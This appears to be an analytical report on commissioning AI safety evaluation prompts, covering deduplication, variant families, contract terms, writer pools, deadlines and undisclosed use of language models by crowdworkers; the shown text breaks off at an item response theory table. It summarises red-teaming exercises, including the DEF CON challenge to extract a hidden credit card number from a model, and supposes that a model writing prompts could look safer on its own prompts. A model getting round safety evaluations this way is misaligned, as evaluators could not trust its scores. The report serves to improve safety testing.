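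Rouge-L scores two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, even with gaps. It gives the charity pair 0.75. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a benchmark for requests that could be innocent or harmful, drops prompts that score above 0.7, so it would catch this pair.

Finding near-duplicates in a large dataset requires a shortcut such as MinHash, which compares compact summaries of the texts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that this method can miss matching pairs and does not assess meaning. A buyer with 12,000 prompts does not need the shortcut, because a computer can compare all 72 million pairs directly.

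Embeddings capture some of the meaning, so *DecomposeRL* (2026) added an embedding check to its data cleaning to catch paraphrases that MinHash missed. The similarity threshold is hard to set. *SafetyFlow* chose 0.75 after finding that 0.9, its agents' usual choice, left too many near-duplicates. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) raised its threshold to 0.8 because texts about computer security all resemble each other, and had a language model check some of the matches. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) compared embedding scores with judgements of whether pairs of programming problems were duplicates, and put the practical threshold between 0.5 and 0.6. Similarity scores depend on the embedding model and the subject, so it would be a mistake to copy any of these thresholds into a contract for safety prompts.

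A buyer can set its own threshold by drawing perhaps 300 pairs from across the range of scores and asking two people who cannot see the scores which pairs are duplicates. Even a good threshold needs human checks afterwards, because a category of 1,000 prompts contains 499,500 pairs, and software that wrongly flags one pair in a thousand will make about 500 mistakes. Grouping adds further errors, because if prompt A resembles B and B resembles C, the software may put all three in one family even though A and C have little in common.

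### When variants are worth buying

Some repetition is useful. Suppose a test set contains 100 requests, each worded ten ways, and two systems each violate the rules on 50 of the 1,000 prompts. The first fails on all ten wordings of five requests, while the second fails on one wording each of 50 requests. Both have a violation rate of 5%, but a user who tries all ten wordings will get harmful help with 5% of requests from the first system and 50% from the second. An evaluator can see this difference only if the test set includes variants and labels showing which ones belong together.

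*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) makes this argument about tests that score each prompt in isolation, and offers 10,000 prompts in controlled families of paraphrases as an alternative. *OpenSafeIntent* first removes accidental near-duplicates, then adds exactly four paraphrases of each ambiguous prompt to test whether a model's behaviour is stable. METR also wanted variants when it bought tasks from outside developers. In its *Implementation* guide, it asks developers to put variants in the same task family, and requires separate quality checks only for those that change the goal or the setting substantially. According to METR's *Introduction*, the bounty was $300 for each hour a professional would need for the task, so it depended on the size of the task rather than the number of variants. METR closed the scheme to new submissions in November 2024.

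A supplier in a hurry produces a different kind of repetition. It may write forty unlabeled versions of one request and none of the next, choosing wordings because they are quick to write. An evaluator can learn little about consistency from these prompts.

### Contract wordings that count families

A buyer can ask for families explicitly. These terms are illustrative, and use the earlier assumption that an original takes ten minutes to write and a variant two:

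| Term | Counting items | Counting families |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery quota | 1,000 prompts per hazard category | 200 families per category, each with one original and four variants |
| Price | $2 per prompt | $2 per original and 40 cents per variant, for at most four variants |
| Definition | None | Prompts that seek the same harmful help by the same tactic are one family, whatever names, places, wording or language they use |
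| Labels | Category and type of user | Also a family number and the change made in each variant |
| Disputes | None | If two reviewers agree that two families are the same, they count as one, and the supplier may write a replacement |
| Shortfall | A penalty for missing items | The supplier may stop early and receive payment for the families it has delivered |

At these prices, writers earn $12 an hour whether they write originals or variants. The supplier still gains by passing off a variant as an original, so the contract needs the clause on disputes. The shortfall clause addresses the cause of the padding more directly, because it lets a supplier that runs out of ideas after 160 families say so. The buyer can then hire someone else or accept that the subject is nearly exhausted.

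Under these terms, 1,000 prompts cost $720 per category. The same money would buy 360 prompts if they were all originals. If ρ is 0.6, the 200 families estimate the violation rate as precisely as 294 independent prompts would, so a buyer who only wants that rate should buy just originals. The families are better value for a buyer who also wants to measure consistency. If the buyer later divides the set into public and hidden parts, it should keep each family in one part.

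The definition of a family of near-duplicate prompts has to suit the hazard. A system will rarely treat a request for a fake charity appeal differently because it mentions orphans instead of flood victims, but it may well refuse to insult one religious group and agree to insult another. For hate, the buyer could order 40 different requests, each written once for each of the same five groups. The buyer could then compare results across groups, and the supplier could not fill the quota by repeating one insult with 200 different names.

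## Instructions, writer pools and the range of harms covered

A test set with no near-duplicates can still leave out whole kinds of harm. For example, a fraud test set could contain a thousand distinct prompts about stolen credit cards and none about fake charities or pension scams. The range of harms covered depends largely on the instructions writers receive and on who the writers are.

### How instructions steer writers

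The loosest approach is to let writers choose which harms to cover. Ganguli and colleagues, whose Anthropic dataset contained the insult template, asked workers to get a model to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". They suggested some topics but did not define harm, and they encouraged workers to stay within their own tolerance for upsetting material. This was considerate, but it probably left the most upsetting subjects thinly covered.

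A quota for each category stops writers from skipping any, but they can still choose the easiest subjects within each one. Of 1,000 prompts about fraud, 900 could be about phishing emails. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that a dataset was representative because it had samples from every category in a published taxonomy. One prompt per category would meet that standard, though this practitioner also tried to vary the prompts. Another practitioner's team, building a set about stigmas, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the US. A quota can't correct that choice, because writers never see the missing categories.

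The most restrictive approach divides the order into cells, each a combination such as fraud, a naive user and a request for a letter. Twelve hazard categories, two types of user and five uses make 120 cells, so an order for 12,000 prompts allows 100 per cell. Adding a choice of four tactics makes 480 cells of 25 prompts each. Small cells keep writers from drifting towards a favourite subject, but some combinations will make little sense, and writers can keep only a limited number of requirements in mind.

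Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and then ran 22,500 simulated attacks, varying only the instructions. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named a harm broadly, 16.1% when they were more specific and 17.3% when they were most specific. Their conclusion that coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery" is plausible, but the simulations measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of harm they covered, and AI models wrote the attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also considers instructions and team make-up important.

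### Equal quotas for unequal harms

Many buyers order the same number of items in every category, as MLCommons did for AILuminate, which works well for measuring each category separately. Suppose 40% of the harmful requests a chatbot receives concern fraud and 0.1% concern biological weapons. A buyer that divided 12,000 items in those proportions would get 4,800 about fraud and 12 about biological weapons, far too few to test the more dangerous subject.

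The difficulty comes when someone averages the results. If a system violates the rules on 8% of fraud prompts and 1% of prompts in each of the other 11 categories, its overall rate with equal quotas is about 1.6%. Weighted by what users actually request, it is 3.8%:

overall rate = 0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 1% = 3.8%

Weighting by severity would give another figure. An evaluator with results by category can apply any of these weights after delivery and so correct for equal quotas. The reweighted figure is less precise, though. If items are independent, its standard error is 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.11 for the simple average, because fraud has 40% of the weight but only a twelfth of the items.

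Equal quotas also produce unequal coverage, because some categories are much broader than others. If writers pick ideas at random, 1,000 prompts will cover about 99% of a category with 200 possible ideas but only about 18% of one with 5,000. The supplier will have to repeat ideas to meet the quota in the narrower category.

Without quotas, people concentrate on a few subjects. In 2023 the DEF CON hacker conference held a public contest in which 2,244 people attacked models from eight developers. Each person had 50 minutes to attempt as many of the 21 challenges as they could, according to the organizers' announcement on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 2,350 conversations for the most popular challenge, extracting a hidden credit card number, and 191 for the least popular, showing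 that a model overcorrects for a minority group. Six challenges accounted for half of all 17,469 conversations.

Higher rewards did not clearly make coverage of harms more even. The broadcaster KQED reported that contestants could earn 20 points for false claims about politics and 50 for bias against a group. The categories in the slides that most closely match these had 741 and 773 conversations. The extra points may have only made up for a harder task.

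### The STAR study

The best-documented use of cell-by-cell instructions is Google DeepMind's *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024). In January 2024, the researchers collected 8,360 dialogues in which US residents tried to make a model break a rule. They paid participants for their time, at a local living wage. For each dialogue, software generated instructions specifying the rule to break, how aggressive to be and what kind of use to imitate, such as fact-finding. Participants chose their own topic but had to commit to it before they began. For rules on hate and stereotypes, the instructions also named a target from a list of 15: four racial or ethnic groups, three genders, and eight combinations of the two.

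Weidinger and colleagues compared the STAR data with data from Anthropic and the DEF CON contest. They took up to 4,000 dialogues from each set, mapped them by their embeddings, and used software to group them into 20 clusters. They inspected the map visually and concluded that STAR had "comparably broad coverage and low clustering" despite its more specific instructions.

They also published the number of dialogues in each cluster, which allows a rough check. One measure of spread is the effective number of clusters:

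effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₂₀²)

Each s is the share of a dataset's dialogues in one cluster. The result is 20 if the dialogues are spread evenly and 1 if they are all in one cluster.

| | Anthropic, 2022 | DEF CON, 2023 | STAR, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Open-ended, with suggested topics | 21 set challenges | Up to five requirements per dialogue |
| Pay | Mostly per five conversations | Prizes for the top three | By time |
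| Share in the two largest clusters | 37% | 30% | 42% |
| Effective number of clusters | 8.3 | 10.3 | 7.4 |

By this measure, STAR was the most concentrated of the three. Its two largest clusters concern gender and race, in line with the instructions. The measure is crude because the choice of 20 clusters is arbitrary and a cluster such as "Racism" may contain more variety than one about passwords. Still, the counts do not support a claim that STAR covered a wider range of harms than the other two.

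The comparison also could not isolate the effect of instructions, since pay, models and dates differed too. The embeddings include the models' replies, so a model that refuses in a distinctive way can create its own cluster. The DEF CON models varied a great deal in how they refused. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints the organizers' summary, notes that some were research models with little safety training.

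The DEF CON contestants were mostly doing what the organizers had asked, much like the participants in STAR. Weidinger and colleagues describe the DEF CON instructions as more open-ended than their own and say that contestants drifted into unintended areas such as personal data, but the most popular challenge was to extract a credit card number. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, also describe an event with 21 set vulnerabilities to find.

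Both datasets are therefore reasonable evidence that instructions control what people write about. That control was useful in STAR. Its instructions named combinations of race and gender, and the researchers needed those labels to show that the model's failures on some combinations differed from what its results for race and gender separately would predict.

The map also included dialogues that real users had flagged. Of the 438 dialogues in a cluster about software and image analysis, 426 came from these users and none from STAR. This shows how much dialogues written to detailed instructions can differ from actual use. It is not necessarily a gap in safety testing, because some users may only have been reporting bad code and STAR did not let participants upload files.

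### When a few people write most of the set

A pool of writers can be effectively much smaller than its headcount if a few of them write most of the items. About 50 of Anthropic's 324 workers wrote 80% of the attacks. Using the same formula for writers instead of clusters, the pool was equivalent to at most about 77 equally productive workers.

Models can learn the habits of such prolific writers. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three sets of questions and sentences written by crowdworkers. One, OpenBookQA, has 5,457 questions based on scientific facts, and a single writer produced 24% of them. Including the writer's identity with each question raised the accuracy of BERT, a small language model from 2018, from 52.2% to 56.4%. In five trials, the researchers also trained BERT without the work of five less prolific writers, then tested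 it on those writers' questions. Its accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random selection of questions.

Geva and colleagues tested whether the questions from unfamiliar writers were simply harder. When they moved as much as 30% of a prolific writer's questions into the training data, accuracy on that writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points. Accuracy apparently depended on having training examples from the same writer. The effect was much weaker in MNLI, a far larger dataset with 380 writers.

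A developer that trains on the public part of a safety test set might similarly teach its model to refuse prompts in those writers' style. If the same people wrote the hidden part, the model's score there would look too good. Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for training and test data, and a buyer could assign each writer to either the public or the hidden part. But one group may write harder prompts, which would make the two scores difficult to compare. It is unknown how much using the same writers for both parts would affect current models' scores.

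The contract can also cap the number of items per writer, but a low cap wastes skill. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), most participants struggled at first and improved markedly after their first successful attack. Suppose each writer needs two hours of paid training, then takes 15 minutes for each of the first 20 prompts and 10 minutes for each one after that. An order for 12,000 prompts would cost this much at $12 an hour:

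| Cap per writer | Writers needed | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 prompts | 300 | 3,100 | $37,200 |
| 200 prompts | 60 | 2,220 | $26,640 |

A cap within each category is a cheaper compromise. If nobody may write more than 50 of the 1,000 fraud prompts, that category needs at least 20 writers, but the same 20 could also write the other 11 categories. No one person's idea of fraud would dominate, though the whole set would then reflect the ideas of only 20 people. To enforce either cap, the buyer needs an anonymous writer number on every row.

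### Writers who are hard to recruit

Some gaps remain because the right writers are hard to find. Weidinger and colleagues wanted members of each targeted group to write half the attacks on it. They could not recruit enough non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men, so their data contain fewer attacks on those groups. About six of their 313 participants (1.9%) identified as non-binary. A supplier with a strict quota for such a group would probably have a handful of people fill it, which would bring back the problem of relying on too few writers.

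It is less clear whether writers need to belong to the group. In STAR, members got the model to break the intended rule in 26% of attacks and outsiders in 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But success rates don't show whether the attacks resemble the abuse that group members face.

Buyers may also struggle to find out who the writers are. Of the 115 Anthropic workers who answered a demographic survey, 94 were white, three were Asian and one was Hispanic. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not connect these answers to the attacks. For *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multicultural safety benchmark, only 34 of 107 contributors in Singapore and South Korea returned a similar survey. These contributors rated responses rather than writing prompts, but a buyer checking a supplier's writers would face the same difficulty.

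The most detailed recent evidence on local writers comes from *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), which collected prompts for image generators. The researchers contracted with four universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states. Each was to recruit up to 200 students and produce 5,000 prompts in 12 weeks. Each delivered between 4,805 and 5,547 distinct prompts, which had more cultural and linguistic variety than those from an earlier online contest open to anyone. Some Nigerian students flagged a picture of a cat's eye as harmful because of an association between cats and witchcraft. A quota for each harm category would probably not produce that example, because few hazard lists include a category that fits it.

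The students also attended workshops and received daily guidance, and their supervisors got monthly examples of novel and repetitive prompts. The project was also larger than the contest, which had only 2,396 distinct prompts. Any of these factors could have increased variety.

The Indian universities paid fixed sums with weekly quotas, while those in Ghana and Nigeria paid per prompt. Comparing the two forms of pay is not informative, because the two universities that paid per prompt differed more from each other than from the rest. Participants averaged 61 distinct prompts each in Ghana and 26 in Nigeria, with the Indian universities in between.

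Other work is consistent with Tattle's experience with local experts in Hindi. *TukaBench* (2026) found that prompts written or adapted for African settings generally exposed more failures than direct translations from English, though not for every model. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports that UbuntuGuard, a benchmark built from queries by 155 African experts, found that English-centred tests overstate how safe models are in other languages. Having a language model imitate varied writers is cheaper and adds variety, according to *PersonaTeaming* (2026), but the imitations lack real experience and can be stereotyped.

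### Estimating what is still missing

A buyer who orders prompts in batches can estimate whether another batch will add anything new. The method grew out of Alan Turing's code-breaking work at Bletchley Park with I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. The buyer sorts n items into types and counts the types that appear exactly once, f₁. Then

chance that the next item is of a new type ≈ f₁ / n

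This follows from putting the items in random order. The last item's type is new only if it appears once in the whole set. Each of the n items is equally likely to come last, and f₁ of them have a type that appears once, so the chance that the last item's type is new is f₁/n. Strictly, this is the chance for the nth item rather than the next one, but with hundreds of items the difference is negligible. *Forking* (2026) gives the exact relationship.

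Trushkowsky, Kraska and colleagues applied the method to answers from Mechanical Turk workers in *Getting It All from the Crowd* (2012). Workers asked to name US states gave new ones quickly at first, then mostly repeated each other. The researchers proposed letting customers pay as they go and decide whether a more complete list is worth the extra cost.

For prompts, a type could be a family of near-duplicates. Suppose the buyer pays $2 an item and considers each new type worth $10. The most it should pay for another item is $10 multiplied by the chance that the item is new:

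| Cell | Items | Types seen once | Chance the next is new | Cost per new type at $2 | Most worth paying per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, naive user | 400 | 20 | 5% | $40.00 | $0.50 |
| Fraud, knowledgeable user | 400 | 120 | 30% | $6.67 | $3.00 |
| Defamation, knowledgeable user | 80 | 48 | 60% | $3.33 | $6.00 |

The buyer should stop ordering in the first cell and continue in the second. Writers have neglected the third, so the buyer could raise the price to $4 or $5 to attract them. The last estimate is rough because it is based on only 80 items, and the true chance could easily be 45% or 75%. Sorting items into finer types also raises the estimate, so the buyer should not leave the sorting to a supplier that wants to sell more.

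The formula assumes that items arrive like random draws, but paid writers do not work that way. A writer who submits fifty different ideas can add as many as fifty types seen only once, even if other writers would soon repeat those ideas. *Estimating the Impact of Unknown Unknowns on Aggregate Query Results* (2015) found that most of the related estimators it tested gave estimates that were far too high when one overambitious worker did this.

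Padding causes the opposite error. If every idea comes with nine variations, no type appears only once and the estimate is zero, even if the writers have covered little of the subject. The buyer should therefore count each type only once per writer before calculating the estimate, and limit how much any one writer contributes.

Even a good estimate applies only to the current writers and instructions. A pool of American writers could run out of ideas for prompts about hatred without ever mentioning caste. A buyer can check for this by having ten people from a different background write 20 prompts each for a cell that looks finished. If 60 of those 200 prompts belong to types the set lacks, the buyer needs different writers more than another batch from the same ones.

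## Deadlines and prompts written by language models

Finding different writers takes time, which a supplier with a close deadline may not have. The deadline applies to the whole order, so a supplier with half the time can in principle hire twice as many writers, but new writers need training. Suppliers with short deadlines also tend to skip the steps that take about as many days however many people work on them.

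### What a short deadline removes

A pilot round is easy to skip because it delays the start and yields few usable prompts. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a review of how to measure agreement between annotators, recommends pilots and expert feedback, partly because they help separate unclear instructions from questions on which people genuinely disagree. Without a pilot, the supplier learns that its instructions are unclear only when it sees the finished prompts.

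Feedback between batches limits how many prompts a misunderstanding can spoil. Suppose writers misread a hazard definition and get 15% of their prompts wrong. If the supplier delivers 2,000 prompts a week and the buyer takes a week to respond, the writers will produce 600 wrong prompts before they correct the mistake. If all 12,000 prompts arrive on the last day, 1,800 will be wrong, and replacing them at ten minutes each will take 300 unplanned hours.

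Review comes last, so if writing overruns by a week and the delivery date stays fixed, reviewers usually have a week less to check the items.

Writers also need time to think beyond the obvious ideas. Tattle's experts, who had only six short workshops, raised some regional forms of violence only after long discussion.

### Time limits and the quality of labels

The evidence on time pressure comes from people who label or rate things, and mostly concerns the time allowed for each task rather than the deadline for a whole order. James concludes that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and may make annotators agree for the wrong reasons. If hurried annotators agree because they all choose the obvious answer, prompt writers under time pressure may well produce the same obvious prompts.

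James also reports that strict limits on viewing time reduce performance, citing *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024), a study of image classification. Moderate limits may be harmless. Crowdworkers who classified tweets did significantly worse when they spent less than 90 seconds on a task, but spending longer than that made no difference, according to *Integrating Crowdsourcing and Active Learning for Classification of Work-Life Events from Tweets* (2020).

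*Much Ado About Time* (2016), a study of video labelling, found that the time workers spent correlated at 0.227 with recall (the share of correct labels they found) and at 0.036 with precision (the share of their labels that were correct). Squaring these figures suggests that time explains about 5% of the variation in recall and almost none in precision. The researchers considered the trend too slight to matter.

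In these two comparisons, workers who took less time may have been better at the task, which would hide some of the harm from rushing. The tweet study suggests that quality drops when workers spend less than some minimum time. Prompt writing probably has a minimum too, but we can't tell from this evidence whether it is eight minutes or two.

A worker who rated answers from Google's chatbot Gemini for the contractor GlobalLogic said that after six months her time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. Within that limit she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words, sometimes more. Her account comes from a September 2025 Guardian report, which Casilli reproduces in part in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. Reading 500 words takes about two minutes, so with one response per task, the time left for checking and rating fell from 28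 minutes to 13. This is one anonymous worker's account, and it does not establish whether her ratings got worse.

### How Toloka produced its AILuminate prompts

Toloka had six weeks to deliver its prompts for AILuminate. Its account of the work is marketing material, so it is evidence only of what the company says it did.

Toloka first wrote guidelines based on MLCommons' requirements and created 200 example prompts with a team of experts. It then divided the 12 hazard categories into 375 subcategories (for instance, from violent crimes to murder and then manslaughter). For each combination of subcategory and type of user, it created several scenarios, and for each scenario it chose a technique, such as asking for instructions or for the model's opinion. A language model generated prompts from this material, using the expert prompts as examples. Trained experts accepted, improved or rejected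 the results. Toloka separately translated the English prompts into French, with human and automated checks.

It also scheduled weekly deliveries so that MLCommons could review prompts and send feedback, a step that short deadlines tend to remove.

The six-week deadline alone did not rule out writing the prompts by hand. At ten minutes each, 12,000 English prompts would take 2,000 hours to write, or about nine people working full time for six weeks. If preparation took three of those weeks, the supplier would need about 17 writers, plus people to check their work.

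The structure made it easy to spread prompts evenly, at an average of 32 per subcategory. But there were only 200 expert examples. If each belonged to one subcategory, at least 175 subcategories had none, and the language model had to work from examples for other subcategories. Toloka does not report how many prompts its experts rejected or rewrote, so readers cannot tell how much of the final wording came from the experts.

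Toloka describes three types of user, including an ordinary person with safe intentions who asks which household substances need care. This fits poorly with the published specification, in which Ghosh and colleagues describe two types of user, both malicious or vulnerable. Systems will seldom give harmful answers to questions like the ordinary person's, so including many of them would lower the violation rate. Toloka doesn't say how many there are.

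### The "human-authored" prompts

In April 2026, MLCommons described the v1.0 dataset as "24,000 human-authored prompts". Toloka, one of its suppliers, says it scaled up its work through "synthetic prompt generation". The three core suppliers provided roughly equal numbers, and MLCommons drew its practice and official sets at random from the same group of prompts, so about 8,000 of the 24,000 probably came from Toloka. (Toloka's own total of 24,000 counts English and French together.)

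The sourcing rules that Ghosh and colleagues describe allowed machine-generated text. They required suppliers to declare it, which would have been pointless if MLCommons had banned it. Toloka's account conflicts with the later description, and neither explains the discrepancy.

MLCommons should have the information to answer this question, because the declarations came with the prompts. It could publish how many prompts each supplier declared as containing machine-written text without revealing any confidential prompt. In the same April announcement, it said that every prompt will in future carry a record of who wrote it, when and how they wrote it, and why MLCommons included it.

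### Why piece rates and deadlines both favour using a model

Toloka made machine generation part of its production process. A writer can also use a model without telling anyone, and pay per item gives them a strong incentive to. Suppose a writer can get a prompt from a model, glance at it and submit it in 30 seconds. At $2 an item, this earns $240 an hour, compared with $12 an hour for writing original prompts. If the only penalty is non-payment, reviewers have to catch 95% of the generated prompts for honest writing to pay as much.

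A deadline puts pressure on writers even when they are paid by the hour. Suppose ten writers have three weeks, or 1,200 hours in total, to produce 12,000 prompts. Writing them all by hand would take 2,000 hours. If checking a machine draft takes one minute, the writers can finish on time only by using a model to draft about 5,300 prompts, or 44% of the order. They don't gain directly from using the model, but their supervisor does, and a supervisor who sets a target of ten prompts an hour is in effect telling them to find a quicker method.

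### How many workers use models

The first well-known estimate dates from 2023. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarize research abstracts. From keystrokes and software trained to recognize machine-written text, they estimated that 33–46% had used a language model. The newest measurements come from Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, who collected answers to a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025:

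| Task | Platform | Year of data | Estimated share using a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing abstracts | Mechanical Turk | 2023 | 33–46% |
| Summarizing abstracts | Prolific | 2023 | 33–35% |
| Five-minute survey | Prolific | 2025 | 8% |
| Ten-minute survey | Prolific | 2025 | 2% |
| Five-minute survey | Mechanical Turk | 2025 | 84% |

The table does not show that language model use on Prolific fell, because the tasks and methods differ. Each 2025 figure comes from about 50 people. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. Still, the gap between the two platforms is far too large to be due to chance. The platform where a supplier recruits its writers may matter more than the instructions it gives them.

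Xu and Malkin could not be certain who had used a model. Their main rule flagged people who copied a passage of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open question. They also flagged anyone who admitted using a model. Two odd questions were also useful. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users chose a scientist, six of them Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153 participants. When asked the shape of a red ball, most suspected users called it a sphere, while most others called it round or a circle.

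In Xu and Malkin's study, speed was a poor clue to language model use. Suspected users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference could be chance. In the survey reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 100 respondents had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 had seen machine-written answers, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast work as a sign. Researchers who watch for fast workers will find fast ones, so their experience does not contradict Xu and Malkin's result.

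The slow times also suggest that some people use a model to save effort rather than time. Prompt writers could save more time than survey respondents, because one request to a model can produce fifty prompts, while each survey question needs its own answer.

### Strengths and weaknesses of machine-written prompts

Machine-written prompts can be much cheaper than expert-written ones and are not necessarily worse. If an expert needs two minutes to check a draft and rejects a share r of drafts, each accepted prompt takes 2 / (1 − r) minutes of expert time. If writing an original takes ten minutes, a machine-written prompt takes only four when half the drafts are rejected. Ignoring the cost of running the model, generation stays cheaper until experts reject 80% of drafts.

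A language model can also write the 32nd prompt about a narrow subcategory as readily as the first, which makes it easy to produce the same number of prompts for each category.

Xu and Malkin's survey suggests what a buyer loses when language models write the prompts. Answers about drone data that were suspected to be machine-written covered a median of four themes, compared with one for other answers. But they were more alike, with an average embedding similarity of 0.535 compared with 0.347. Only 11% of suspected model users wanted their data deleted, compared with almost 30% of other participants. A set of machine-written prompts could similarly mention every kind of fraud and still underrepresent the questions people ask most often.

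In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), summaries that software classified as machine-written were more similar to each other than human ones and kept more of the essential keywords (40% compared with 31%).

Velutharambath and colleagues found the same trade-off while analysing their own data. They used the language model Qwen to list the themes in researchers' comments, while two of the team did the same by hand. Qwen's list contained two themes worth adding to their 26, but also many near-duplicates.

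These results may exaggerate the problem for test sets. Someone using a model to complete a survey has no reason to ask it for variety, while Toloka's process specified a subcategory, user, scenario and technique. Such instructions could produce real variety or the same style in 375 settings, depending on the model and the instructions. A buyer would have to measure the variety, because an expert who reads one draft at a time will not notice that forty of them begin the same way.

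The model that writes the prompts may also have an advantage when evaluators test it. It could recognize its own habits of phrasing, or it could decline to write the most extreme requests and so leave them out. To check for this, a buyer can have two models write prompts for the same categories and test both models on both sets. With invented numbers, the violation rates might be:

| System tested | On prompts by model A | On prompts by model B |
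|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3% | 5% |
| Model B | 6% | 4% |

The prompts written by model A and those written by model B are equally hard on average, with a failure rate of 4.5%, but each model looks safer on the prompts it wrote. A buyer who ordered only from a supplier using model A would conclude that A is twice as safe as B. Mixing prompts from several models and from people would reduce this bias, as long as each category has the same mix.

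All of this requires the buyer to know which prompts came from a model, and from which one.

### Disclosure clauses and why they are hard to enforce

A contract can ban language models, allow them with disclosure, or leave them unmentioned. AILuminate's suppliers had to disclose any use of them. Mercor, which hires people to review ChatGPT material, told the news site 404 Media that its contracts "strictly prohibit" using language models for the work and that it removes anyone it confirms has used them.

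Some contractors still use AI despite the ban. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom worked for Mercor. One said that people use AI "all the time" and that many in a group of thousands had been caught. Another admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter.

In the $2 example, the threat of dismissal should be very effective. Cheating earns a writer $2 in half a minute, when honest work would earn 10 cents. If a writer who gets caught loses the $2 and a week's pay of $480, cheating loses money on average once reviewers catch more than about 0.4% of machine-written prompts (1.90 ÷ 482). Contractors who cheat anyway presumably think nobody will notice, or don't much want the job. The contractor with the letter told Cox that they "felt no joy in the work".

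Proving a breach is difficult. Under the rules in an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers must judge the overall pattern and may not use AI detection software, because it is unreliable. They also may not explain their suspicions, since workers could then hide the signs. This secrecy makes sense for catching people, but honest writers cannot answer an accusation if they don't know what it is.

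False accusations could be common. Suppose a language model wrote 100 of 1,000 prompts, and reviewers flag 80% of those and 5% of the rest. They would flag 80 model-written prompts and 45 human-written ones, so more than a third of the flags would be wrong.

Workers who are asked whether they used a language model do not always admit it. Of 31 workers whom Veselovsky and colleagues caught with their strictest checks, only 11 admitted using one. In Xu and Malkin's surveys, everyone on Prolific denied it, even though the question promised that the answer would not affect their pay. Those who denied it included five people whose copying and pasting had raised suspicion. On Mechanical Turk, 39% admitted it.

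Preventive measures somewhat reduce workers' use of language models, but they have drawbacks. In an experiment with 720 workers, Veselovsky and colleagues reduced estimated use from 28% to 16% by directly telling people not to use models and either showing the text as an image or disabling copying and pasting. A gentler request to write summaries in their own words had little effect. Disabling pasting also removes one of the best clues about who used a model. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use models, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data.

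Keystroke records may work less well for prompts than for surveys, where Xu and Malkin thought few people would retype a model's answers because it would not save time. Retyping a 20-word prompt takes about half a minute, while thinking of an original one takes ten minutes in the running example. To catch retyping, a supplier would have to look for writers who type complete prompts without pausing or changing anything.

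A disclosure clause is more likely to work if writers don't lose pay by declaring that they used a model. If a contract pays $2 for a human prompt and 40 cents for a declared machine draft, a writer loses $1.60 on each machine draft they declare. An hourly wage removes that loss, provided nobody has to meet a target that only a model could reach. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest recording which tool a worker used, for what kind of help and how heavily. A buyer could then treat a corrected comma differently from a generated prompt.

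The buyer also needs the supplier to pass the declarations on, and a supplier that has promised human writing may prefer not to ask for them. One possible check is to have a random sample of writers each write 20 prompts on a supervised video call and compare them with the prompts they submitted earlier. Some people will write worse when watched, so a difference would justify a closer look but would not prove a breach.

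## Paying for difficult items

Writers who are paid a flat price per item earn less per hour when they attempt hard items, which take longer. Suppose an ordinary prompt takes ten minutes to write, while one that gets past a safety filter takes forty, counting failed attempts. At $2 an item, a writer earns $12 an hour from ordinary prompts and $3 from hard ones. A $6 bonus for each hard prompt would raise the hourly rate for hard ones to $12 as well, but the buyer would need a rule for deciding which prompts qualify.

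Most of the documented payment rules come from capability tests, which measure whether a system can answer a question rather than whether it refuses a harmful request. Difficulty should be easier to verify in capability questions than in safety prompts because capability questions have correct answers, but buyers have still often paid for questions that were hard only because they contained errors.

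### Difficulty and discrimination

Psychologists who design exams distinguish an item's difficulty from its discrimination, which is how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The two-parameter item response model includes both:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a system passes the item, and e is the constant 2.718... θ (theta) is the system's ability, which in a safety test means its resistance to harmful requests. The item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale, so a system whose θ equals b passes half the time. The item's discrimination, a, determines how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point.

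Suppose a weaker system has θ = 0 and a stronger one has θ = 1:

| Prompt | a | b | Weaker system passes | Stronger system passes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
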